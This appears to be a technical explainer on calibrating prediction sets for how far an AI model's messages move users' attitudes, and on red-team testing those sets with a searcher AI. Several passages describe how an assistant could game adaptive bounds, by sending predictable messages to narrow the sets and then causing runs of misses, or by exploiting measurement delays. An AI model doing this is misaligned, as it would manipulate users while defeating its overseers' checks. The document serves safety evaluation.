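Suppose the assistant in the running example sends the strongest message whose set stays at or below a change of 10 points, which has intensity (10 − r)/4 for a radius of r. The engineers start with a cautious radius of 6, so the assistant sends messages of intensity 1, and the responses give a q of 3. If they then cut the radius to 3, the intensity rises to 1.75. The model underestimates the average response at that intensity by 6 points, so the set covers only 5% of responses. Recalibrating on those responses gives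 a radius of about 8.3, which lowers the intensity to about 0.4. Errors are small at that intensity, so the next recalibration reduces the radius to 3 again. The cycle repeats because each radius is calibrated for the policy that produced the data, and using it changes the policy to one it doesn't fit.

### Widening the set before the policy changes

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break this cycle by adding a margin before each change. In round j, the engineers run policy πⱼ, record fresh responses and compute the conformal radius qⱼ. The radius for the next policy is

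$$r_{j+1}=q_j+c\,\lVert\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert.$$

The double bars stand for the largest difference between the two policies' inputs at any step. The sensitivity constant c bounds how much the prediction error can change per unit of that difference.

As with the earlier filter on revised drafts, the error in predicting any user's response can grow by at most the margin. The engineers choose qⱼ to cover at least 1−α of responses with confidence 1−δ, and the new radius has the same guarantee before the new policy sends anyone a message.

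In the running example, the prediction error grows by 8 points per unit of intensity above 1. Raising the intensity from 1 to 1.25 therefore requires a radius of 3 + 8 × 0.25 = 5, and the set runs from 0 to 10. Its true coverage is about 95%. The extra 5 percentage points come from widening the set on both sides when the responses move only upwards.

The constant would be larger in the paper's own setting, where the predicted path stays the same in every round, because it would have to bound the whole change in the response. That change is 12 points per unit of intensity here, and the set would be 4 ± 6, or −2 to 10.

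Every round also needs new users. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' rank formula requires at least 150 conversations per round, although Vovk's exact condition requires only 29. The risk of an unrepresentative sample accumulates over rounds. Over ten rounds at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one guarantee fails could be as high as 40%. Keeping the total at 5% would require a δ of about 0.005 and, under Vovk's condition, at least 51 conversations per round.

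### Finding a radius that fits its own policy

The margin depends on the next policy, but the assistant needs the next radius to choose that policy. Engineers can handle this by trying different radii, working out which policy each would produce, and taking the smallest radius that is large enough for the policy it produces. This is easy when a planner can compute a policy in a fraction of a second, but it takes a lot of computation if every candidate radius means training another assistant.

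The other solution assumes that the policy changes by at most ℓ per unit of radius. The product κ = cℓ is the gain of the loop: if the radius changes by 1 point, the change in policy can move the errors by at most κ points. The smallest safe radius then has a closed form:

$$r_{j+1}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j\le r_j,\\[2ex]\dfrac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j>r_j.\end{cases}$$

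In the running example, ℓ is 1/4 and κ is 8/4 = 2. With a starting radius of 6 and a q of 3, the first line gives a new radius of (3 + 12)/3 = 5, and the assistant moves to an intensity of 1.25. The new responses give a q of about 4.3, so the next radius is about 4.8 and the next intensity about 1.3. After that, neither changes except through sampling error.

The second line applies when the radius has to grow. Increasing the radius changes the policy, which could increase the errors further, so the new radius has to be larger than q. If κ is 1 or more, the errors could grow as fast as the radius, and no radius is guaranteed to be large enough. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore require κ to be below 1. In the running example κ is not below 1, which causes no problem while the radius shrinks. But if an unrepresentative sample gave a q of 5 when the radius was 4.8, the rule would have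 no solution. The engineers would have to return to an earlier policy or keep the current one and accept a set that goes above 10 points.

Convergence requires a smaller gain. Suppose some radius r* is exactly right for the policy it produces. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1−κ), plus a term for sampling error. This factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. For example, if κ is 0.2 and the sampled q is never off by more than half a point, the radius ends up within 0.5/(1 − 3 × 0.2) = 1.25 points of r*. The coverage guarantee in each round holds even if the radius never converges.

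### Where the sensitivity constant comes from

The engineers can't estimate the constant of 8 from conversations recorded below an intensity of 1. The model's errors are the same at every intensity in that range, so their estimate would be 0. They would then keep a radius of 3 when they moved to an intensity of 1.25, and coverage would fall to 71%.

For machines, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive the constant from limits on how sharply each part of the system can react, which compound over time. If a difference in attitude persists from one message to the next, and each message can add 8 points of error per unit of intensity, the constant for ten messages is 80. Raising the intensity of all ten by 0.25 would then add 20 points to the radius. If differences instead grew with each message, the constant would increase exponentially with the length of the conversation.

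They suggest estimating the constant from data as a less conservative alternative. Engineers would run the policies for a grid of radii and take the steepest change between any two. Under some assumptions about the density of the data, this gives an upper bound with a stated confidence, and the chance that the estimate is too low adds to δ. The grid can cover every radius in a simulation, but doing this with real users would mean deploying the most persuasive policies before knowing whether they are safe.

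Changing the policy in small steps helps, because the engineers can use the data from each step to correct the constant for the range already covered. After moving to 1.25, they would see that the model underestimates responses by about 2 points, and they could also refit it. The next step is still an extrapolation, because the data recorded at 1.25 would not show whether many users react sharply to messages above 1.3.

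The policy bound ℓ can also fail. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues justify it for planners that solve a convex problem with a single best solution. An assistant that picks from a short list of messages might switch from a mild one to a very strong one as soon as the radius falls below some value, in which case no finite ℓ would exist. The search method would still work, since it compares the actual policies, but it would have to allow for the whole jump.

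### A car with a pedestrian, and six quadcopters

In the first case study, a simulated car plans a path past a pedestrian. The pedestrian walks at a constant speed and moves away from the car more strongly as the car gets closer. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. They aimed for 90% coverage of the pedestrian's whole path and used 1,000 simulated runs per round.

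| Rule | Recalibrates every round | Adds a margin | Coverage of the pedestrian's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method, by search or closed form | Yes | Yes | Stayed at the target |
| Recalibration only | Yes | No | Near zero in early rounds, then recovered |
| Calibration in the first round only | No | Yes | Fell to near zero |
| Calibration on a pedestrian who ignores the car | No | No | Fell to near zero |

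With their method, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78, and the car's costs fell. The two rules that never recalibrated used a radius of about 0.54, which gave lower costs but invalid sets.

The rule without a margin probably failed for the same reason as the assistant at the start of this section. The first policy kept the car far away, so the pedestrian hardly reacted and the errors were small. The resulting small radius then let the car come close. In the simulated equations, the pedestrian moves away about six times as fast from a car 1.3 units away as from one 4 units away.

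In the second case study, one quadcopter flies among five others in a simulator. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 3.8 after one round and 1.0 after five. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the quadcopter made better progress towards its goal. This test is much less demanding, because all four rules avoided every collision and recalibration without a margin did not collapse. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say this is because the other quadcopters had trained among machines that avoid collisions, so they behaved much the same whatever the sixth one did.

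The gain κ in this study was 0.6, above the limit of 1/3, so the convergence theorem does not explain why the radius settled. It probably settled because it mostly shrank. For a shrinking radius, the factor in the proof is 2κ/(1+κ), which is 0.75 at this gain and therefore below 1.

The paper's method for combining the five aircraft also has a gap. It calculates a radius for each and uses the largest, which preserves coverage for each aircraft but not for all five at once. The rank it used was much stricter than 90%, which probably made up the difference. Calibrating on the largest error among the five in each run would have avoided the problem.

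### Recalibrating without a margin

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate after each change but add no margin. They average the old radius with the new quantile instead:

$$r_{j+1}=(1-\gamma)\,r_j+\gamma\,q_j.$$

The main experiments used a weight γ of 0.8 or 0.9. When the radius shrinks, averaging is the same as the closed-form update with γ = 1/(1+κ). When the radius has to grow, the closed-form update sets it above the new quantile because the policy is about to change again. Averaging leaves it below the new quantile, so the set is too small even for the policy that produced the data.

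The guarantee therefore applies only once the process has settled. In simulations of three vehicles that all used the method, the miss rate was far above the 10% target in the first round. One version kept the same predictor throughout, and the other retrained it every round.

| Round | Misses, same predictor | Misses, retrained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.9% | 71.3% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 26.8% |
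| 3 | 11.9% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 11.0% | 7.1% |

A single calibration with the same total amount of data missed 40.4%. With two vehicles and a target of 15%, the single calibration was too cautious. It missed only 0.3% of positions, but the vehicle sometimes got stuck, and it reached its goal without a collision in 90.5% of runs, compared with 96.5% and 97% for the iterative versions. A set that isn't recalibrated can therefore be too large as well as too small.

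Binny and Dixit stop when the radius changes by less than a chosen amount between rounds, but meeting this criterion doesn't guarantee convergence. The three-vehicle version with the same predictor met it after four rounds, but its sets started changing again when they kept running it. The swings were larger when the new quantile had more weight. The running example behaves the same way. With averaging, the radius settles if γ is below two-thirds, but with γ = 0.9 it keeps switching between about 3.4 and 7.1. At the smaller radius, the set covers only about 17% of responses.

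Their convergence proof requires the product of two constants to be below 1. The first bounds how much the distribution of paths changes with the radius, and the second bounds how much the radius changes with the distribution, where changes in the distribution are measured by the 1-Wasserstein distance. They argue that the second constant is at most 1 under mild assumptions. But the 1-Wasserstein distance limits only the average movement, and in the running example an average movement of 0.05 points required a radius about 1.6 points larger. The proof therefore needs a stronger assumption than they suggest.

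### Policies that react to the person

The theory behind the car and pedestrian example compares fixed sequences of inputs, but an assistant chooses each message after reading the user's last reply. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such feedback policies. Its controllers change a planned input as little as possible while keeping a machine stable or inside a safe region.

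In one of the paper's examples, a correctly calibrated safety margin causes a safety violation. A state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The controller's model assumes that a positive input raises x, but a positive input actually lowers it. The calibration policy always uses a small negative input, so x rises and every run is safe. The engineers compute a valid 90% bound on the model's error from these runs and give it to the controller. To allow for an error of that size, the controller adds a large positive input, which pushes x down. With the paper's numbers, the error exceeds the bound and x falls below 0 in every run.

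Something similar could happen with an assistant that adds a disclaimer whenever it might be too persuasive. If disclaimers made users trust it more, a wider reachable set would lead to more disclaimers and larger changes in their attitudes.

The repair is the same update with the same gain conditions, but the first policy no longer has to be safe. The distance between two policies is now the largest difference between their inputs in any state the system might reach. For an assistant, this means comparing what both versions would write at every point a conversation could reach. The constant again grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

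### Correcting the set after every response

Engineers can avoid the sensitivity constant altogether by adjusting the set continuously. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced this approach, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. It keeps a working miss level aₜ and computes each set as if aₜ were the permitted miss probability. After each response it updates

$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\eta\,(\alpha-m_t),$$

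where mₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. A miss lowers the level and widens the next set, while a covered response makes the next set slightly narrower.

If the level falls to zero or below, the set includes every possible response, so there can be no miss and the level rises again. It therefore never falls below −η. Adding up the updates over T conversations gives

$$\text{number of misses}\;\le\;\alpha T+\frac{a_1+\eta}{\eta}.$$

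With α and a₁ both at 0.1 and η = 0.01, the number of misses is at most 0.1T + 11. This method needs the weakest assumptions of any in this section, since the bound holds for any sequence of responses, even if an AI chooses its messages to cause misses and users keep changing how they respond.

But the bound applies to the total, not to any particular conversation. A new policy could cause misses in each of its first 12 conversations before the set became unbounded. If the assistant first sent only messages with very predictable effects for 400 conversations, the working level would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 and the sets would become narrow. The assistant could then cause 56 misses in a row, and the overall average would still satisfy the bound.

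Delays make this much worse, because the rule can react only to responses the engineers have already measured. If they measure attitudes a week later and the assistant has 10,000 conversations in that week, all 10,000 could be misses. A low long-run average doesn't help much if the early changes in attitude are large or hard to reverse. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid adaptive methods partly because the guarantees these methods give are averages over time. They add in their 2026 paper that these methods generally give no probabilistic guarantee for control.

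### Whether the process can settle

Engineers can always end the loop by freezing the policy, collecting new conversations under it, and computing a set that the assistant doesn't use to choose its messages. Ordinary conformal prediction then gives the nominal coverage, however sensitive users are, as long as they keep responding in the same way. Calibration is harder when engineers keep retraining the system on data it has influenced.

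Mahrous and Di Pietro study this case for a predictor whose use changes the outcomes it predicts. The predictor is at equilibrium if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. The sensitivity L limits how far the data can move:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{data under } f,\ \text{data under } g)\le L\times\text{distance between } f \text{ and } g.$$

In the lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the probability of default multiplied by the density of applicants near the credit threshold. If a loan changes that probability by 20 percentage points and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, L is 0.2. If all the scores instead lie in a band of width 0.1 around the threshold, L is 2, because the same small change in the threshold affects ten times as many people.

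The paper's main result is that no method can guarantee useful sets at equilibrium for every system with L ≥ 1. The proof compares two systems with a yes-or-no outcome, where the predictor is a single number θ, the predicted probability of a yes. In the first system, the true probability is θ + ε for some small ε, capped at 1 − ε. In the second, it is θ − ε, with a minimum of ε. Retraining pushes the prediction up in the first system until nearly everyone says yes, and down in the second until nearly everyone says no.

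A set that leaves out one of the two answers can be right at only one of these equilibria. But the systems differ by at most 2ε for any given prediction. If ε is small compared with 1/n, engineers with n observations can't tell the systems apart, so they have to guess or include both answers. More data does not solve the problem, because for any n there is another pair of systems with a smaller ε.

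This is a worst-case result, so a particular system with L above 1 may still be easy to predict. The equilibrium in the proof can also take many rounds of retraining to reach. With ε = 0.001 and a starting prediction of 50%, it would take about 500, and a frozen predictor could have valid sets at any point on the way.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also explain why the result doesn't contradict a 2025 paper in which Juan Carlos Perdomo showed that predicted probabilities can match observed frequencies across many subgroups, however strong the feedback. A predictor can be correct that half of a group will say yes without being able to rule out either answer for any member.

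### The cost of feedback below the threshold

Useful guarantees are possible when L is below 1, but they require more data. Suppose the true probability of a yes is a + Lθ. The prediction then settles at a/(1−L), so an error of 1 percentage point in a becomes an error of 2 points at L = 0.5 and 10 points at L = 0.9. Engineers have to estimate a more precisely to compensate, and halving an estimation error takes about four times as much data. The amount of data needed therefore grows as

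$$\frac{1}{(1-L)^2},$$

which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9. If 199 conversations were enough without feedback, the engineers would need roughly 800 and 20,000. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method that gives informative sets can do substantially better in the worst case. One of their two algorithms matches this rate under strong assumptions about the prediction problem. The other assumes less, and its guarantee needs about 8 and 1,000 times as much data.

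Both algorithms retrain repeatedly and then calibrate once on fresh data collected under the final predictor. If that predictor is within a distance d of equilibrium, the data distribution under it differs from the one at equilibrium by at most Ld in total variation, so coverage at equilibrium is at least 1 − α − Ld.

In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, the number of samples needed to bring excess misses below 2 percentage points was close to 107/(1−L)² + 97, which agrees with these rates. The figure of 100 times at L = 0.9 is outside that range, so it is a theoretical prediction. In a second simulation, with L from 0.7 to 1.2, coverage stayed near its target as L approached 1 only because the method returned both answers increasingly often.

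In another experiment, on a public credit dataset, simulated applicants changed their details to get a better result. As the manipulation became stronger, the coverage of sets calibrated on the original data fell well below 90%. Retraining and recalibrating kept coverage close to 90%, but the intervals were wider.

L depends on the scale used to measure the distance between predictors (halving every distance doubles L), so engineers can't simply measure L and compare it with 1. The threshold of 1 is meaningful in the proof because the predictor there is itself a probability, so retraining moves it exactly as far as the data have moved. Distances between the weights of large neural networks have no natural scale.

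The result also concerns a predictor that engineers retrain for accuracy, not an AI that seeks influence. An assistant trained to persuade may keep changing its messages even when the response model predicts every response correctly, so the theory does not guarantee that it will reach an equilibrium. If it does, the equilibrium need not be good for users. Nearly everyone gives the same answer at both equilibria in the impossibility proof, partly because of the predictions. A reachable set could be small and accurate there because the system had made people predictable.

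*Performative Risk Control* (2025), by Victor Li and four co-authors, limits a loss instead of a set. According to Mahrous and Di Pietro, the method adjusts a single threshold so that the average loss stays below a chosen level at every step of retraining, not just at equilibrium. Its sensitivity condition limits how much the expected loss changes with the threshold, not how much the whole distribution changes. Mahrous and Di Pietro object that controlling a loss does not generally give a set that covers the response. This may not matter to engineers who mainly want to limit an assistant's influence, because they can define the loss as the size of the attitude change, as in policy control.

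## Testing the set against an AI that searches for misses

Every repair so far depends on something the calibration data cannot confirm, such as a shift radius or a sensitivity constant. A reviewer who did not build the set can still ask the engineers exactly what their guarantee covers, then have another AI search for cases where the guarantee fails.

### What to ask first

"The set contains 90% of responses" leaves out most of what a reviewer needs to know.

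| Question | What a complete answer includes |
|---|---|
| Which people? | How the engineers recruited them, how many different people (not turns) there are, and how many left before the measurement |
| Which policy? | The model version, instructions, sampling settings and filters behind the calibration messages, and any difference from the deployed assistant |
| Which horizon? | When the engineers measured the response, and whether the probability is for one moment or the whole conversation |
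| Which guarantee? | Whether coverage holds on average over messages or for every permitted message, and with what δ |
| What bounds the shift? | A distance, a cap on likelihood ratios or a sensitivity constant, with the evidence for it |

A complete claim for the running example would be: "If we recruit a new user in the same way and the old assistant picks the message, then with probability at least 90%, averaged over messages, the user's slider will move by an amount within q of 4u by the end of the conversation. We have 95% confidence in this q. We have no bound on the shift once the engineers change or replace the assistant."

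The reviewer should also ask whether the AI, or anyone tuning it, has seen the calibration conversations.

### Freezing the set and running the search

The engineers first freeze the set by fixing the response model and the radius. A second AI, the searcher, then looks for permitted messages whose responses are likely to fall outside the set. It might rank thousands of drafts with its own response model, or train on the reactions of practice users. When the search ends, the engineers freeze the searcher too, let it talk to people who have not yet taken part, and count the misses, with each person providing one trial.

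The holdout bound then applies to the searcher's messages. If the searcher's true miss rate were 10%, 29 independent trials would produce no misses only 4.7% of the time. So 29 trials without a miss support a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence, and 299 support a rate below 1%. The sampling bound of Cheng and colleagues gives the same trial counts when there is only one bin to find.

A good set can easily fail a test that allows no misses. If the searcher's true miss rate is 5%, the set passes the 29-person test only 23% of the time. Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer, but the test then needs more people, and before they start, the engineers have to choose how many misses to allow.

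| Misses allowed | People needed to support a miss rate below 10% | Chance that a set with a 5% miss rate passes | People needed to support a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 59% | 1,049 |

A pass applies only to the searcher used in the test. A better searcher, or the same one with more time, might find misses easily. The engineers should therefore report coverage at several levels of search effort, measured for example in drafts per message or rounds of training. Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains an appeal that always causes a miss, and the searcher recognises it whenever it appears. With 100 drafts per message, this adds about 1 percentage point to the miss rate, which a test on 29 people would probably not detect. With 1,000 drafts it adds up to 10 points, and with 10,000 up to 63. Coverage can therefore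 look flat up to 100 drafts and still fall sharply with more, so the search should be at least as thorough as the optimization behind the deployed assistant.

Each level of effort needs its own trials, and the risk of a wrong bound adds up across levels. With five levels, 99% confidence at each keeps the total risk below 5%. This requires testing 44 people per level, or 220 in all, with no misses.

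A searcher that finds nothing may be bad at searching. To check this, someone else can plant a weakness, for example by narrowing a copy of the set for one kind of message, and see whether the searcher finds it. If the searcher keeps learning during the trials, 29 trials without a miss put an upper bound on its average miss rate over those trials, but not on the miss rate of its final version.

A limited search found no published test of this kind on people. The closest example is the earlier test with deliberately extreme inputs on a simulated linear system.

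### Why a test set wears out

Suppose the assistant fails a test with 12 misses among 100 users, and the engineers block the 12 messages involved. If they score the new version on the remaining recorded conversations, they will find no misses. But if the original misses were due to chance differences between users, blocking those messages removes the recorded misses without changing the true miss rate, which is still about 12%.

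Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, because each step depends on what earlier steps revealed about the same data. The formal study of it began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that even a little reuse can inflate a test score. Its simulated analyst had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so any classifier's true accuracy was 50%. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was not too small, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test set, which the analyst had used in only two steps, to filter attributes and to score the classifier.

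Their first remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns by comparing each result on the training data with the one on the test data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise it returns the test result with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, with less cautious settings than the proof requires.

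The second remedy, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers and stops after a set number of yeses. A similar rule would suit the assistant. Suppose the engineers tune it for up to 20 rounds, learn only whether each version passed, and stop at the first pass. Whenever they test a new version, all the earlier ones have failed, so the results cannot guide the tuning. The engineers only need to allow for 20 chances to pass by luck, so they use a δ of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 per version, which requires 57 test users without a miss instead of 29. The same 57 users could be reused in every round if they did not remember earlier rounds, which is possible for simulated users but not for people.

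The engineers still need a stricter δ if they recruit new people for every round, because one of the 20 versions could pass by luck. With 57 new people per round, they could need up to 1,140 people.

### Checking repeatedly as data accumulate

Engineers will also want to look at the results before a test is finished and keep checking after deployment. The sample sizes above are valid only if they look once. If they look after every conversation and stop at the first favourable result, they will approve a bad set too often.

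Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, give a guarantee that allows for this. With probability at least 1−δ, the sets computed from the first n conversations all have a miss rate of at most α, for every n at once. The method uses the smallest radius that leaves at most a share α − γₙ of the recorded responses outside. For α up to one half, the safety margin is

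$$\gamma_n=1.44\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}\left[2\ln\!\Big(1+\log_2\frac{n}{m}\Big)+\ln\frac{\pi^2}{6\delta}\right]}\qquad\text{for } n\ge m,$$

where m is the first sample size at which the margin is no larger than α. Before that, the set includes every response.

At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, m is 66. In the running example, which has 199 conversations, the radius is the 194th smallest error, compared with the 187th if the engineers calibrate only once. The margin shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√n. Hultberg and colleagues prove that no margin of this form can shrink faster and still hold at every sample size.

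The same margin works for a frozen set. The engineers can approve the set as soon as the observed share of misses is at most α − γₙ, however often they have looked. This could happen after 66 trials with no misses, 199 with at most five, or 1,000 with at most 64. Allowing looks at any time makes the test much stricter, since a single planned look at 199 trials would allow 12 misses.

The proof assumes independent conversations from one distribution, so engineers can check the results often, but they have to restart the count whenever they retrain or otherwise change the assistant. The guarantee also fails if users start responding differently. Hultberg and colleagues have a version for a changed distribution, but it requires exact likelihood ratios. Its margin grows with the sum of the squared ratios, so a few extreme ratios can make the set uninformative for a long time.

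### Why simulated users stand in for people

The searcher succeeds when it moves someone much further than the model predicted, or in the opposite direction. Doing this to volunteers may be unethical, especially for beliefs that affect their lives. Consent offers limited protection because nobody knows beforehand what the searcher will find. Explaining the study afterwards may not undo the change. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a small part of the AI's effect was still measurable five to ten months later.

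Engineers could use only trivial topics, but people may respond differently when they care about the answer. Engineers could also stop the test at the first large change, but by then one person has already been affected. The obvious alternative to testing on people is to have a language model simulate the user, at least during the search.

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, followed this order, though to save money and not for ethical reasons. They first tried ways of encouraging environmentally friendly behaviour on 15,000 synthetic participants, then tested a selection on three groups of about 1,200: real American adults, simulated people with those adults' traits, and entirely invented people. Everyone either read a fixed statement or talked to a chatbot for up to five rounds, and the chatbot was personalised for some of them.

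The simulated and invented participants changed their views significantly, while the real ones barely changed theirs. The simulated participants, who had real people's traits, came closer to the human results than the invented ones did, but still overstated the effects. Even if the simulated and invented participants' responses often fell outside a set, it might therefore have covered nearly all the real participants' responses.

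### Errors in the other direction

Simulated users that react less than people would are more dangerous than ones that overreact, since overreaction mostly causes false alarms. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found both kinds of error. They used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions and publicly mark the replies that change their minds. From these they made 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

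The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with half for guessing. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.08 and 0.18. GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of the replies that had persuaded the real author, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of the replies that had failed to. The forum's users are unusually willing to reconsider, and some may have changed their minds without saying so, but these problems are unlikely to explain why the models erred in opposite directions.

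The models gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did, so a searcher that practises on them may discard some of the messages that would move people most. The models also agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so a second or third model added as a check may repeat the first one's mistakes.

Simulated users also behave differently from people during a conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The AI agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were more polite, gave more information at the start and complained less. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable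 models were not reliably better simulators. When Zhou and colleagues used these findings to rewrite one simulator's instructions, some of its behaviours became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

These tasks concern flights and refunds rather than attitudes, but a simulated user who rarely objects would be a poor way to find messages that provoke people into moving the opposite way. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap for 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, and presents first steps towards reducing it by combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour.

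### How the gap enters the bound

Let a be the upper bound on the miss rate from trials with simulated users, and let g be the largest amount by which people's miss rate could exceed that of simulated users who receive the searcher's messages. Then

$$\Pr_{\text{people}}(\text{miss})\le a+g.$$

With 299 simulated trials and no misses, a is 1%. To support a miss rate below 10%, the engineers have to show that g is less than 9 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues found a gap in success rates as large as 14 points, which would exceed this limit if miss rates differed as much. Even a million simulated trials would not help, because they would reduce only a.

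Measuring g properly would mean sending the searcher's messages to people, which the engineers wanted to avoid. It would also make the simulated trials unnecessary, since 29 people without a miss are enough to support the 10% bound. The simulated trials therefore contribute to the guarantee only if the engineers measure g on milder messages and assume that it is no larger for the searcher's. This assumption is doubtful because a searcher that optimizes against simulated users will favour messages to which those users react unusually.

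Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, show how to include such a gap in a statistical guarantee for ordinary questions. They use only simulated answers to build an interval for the average human answer to a new survey question. An interval from too many simulated answers is narrow but centred on the model's average, so it can miss the human one. They therefore choose the number of simulated answers, k, using earlier questions that real people have answered. They take the largest k such that, for k and every smaller number, the interval misses the observed human average on at most a fraction α/2 of these questions. The limit is α/2 instead of α because the observed averages also contain sampling error. They also widen all the intervals by a fixed factor, since otherwise there might be no k that meets the limit.

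The width of the final interval depends on the number of simulated answers, the number of human answers per earlier question, and the gap between the model and people. Simulating more answers reduces only the part of the width that comes from the first factor. On 385 opinion questions, GPT-4o's simulated answers were as informative as answers from about 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. On school mathematics questions, each of the eight models was only as informative as around 20 students or fewer.

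This guarantee holds on average over questions like the earlier ones, and it covers the population's average answer, not one person's response. An engineer could calibrate a simulator the same way, using messages whose effects on people are known, but a searcher would then pick messages unlike them. The engineer would again need a bound on the shift, this time in the simulator's errors.

Simulated users are still useful for finding misses, because one real miss reveals a problem even without a bound on g. If a searcher finds a message that appears to cause a miss, the engineers can look for its effect in old conversations, try a milder version on a few consenting people, or block it. If they widen the set, they have to freeze the new one and repeat the test with new participants.
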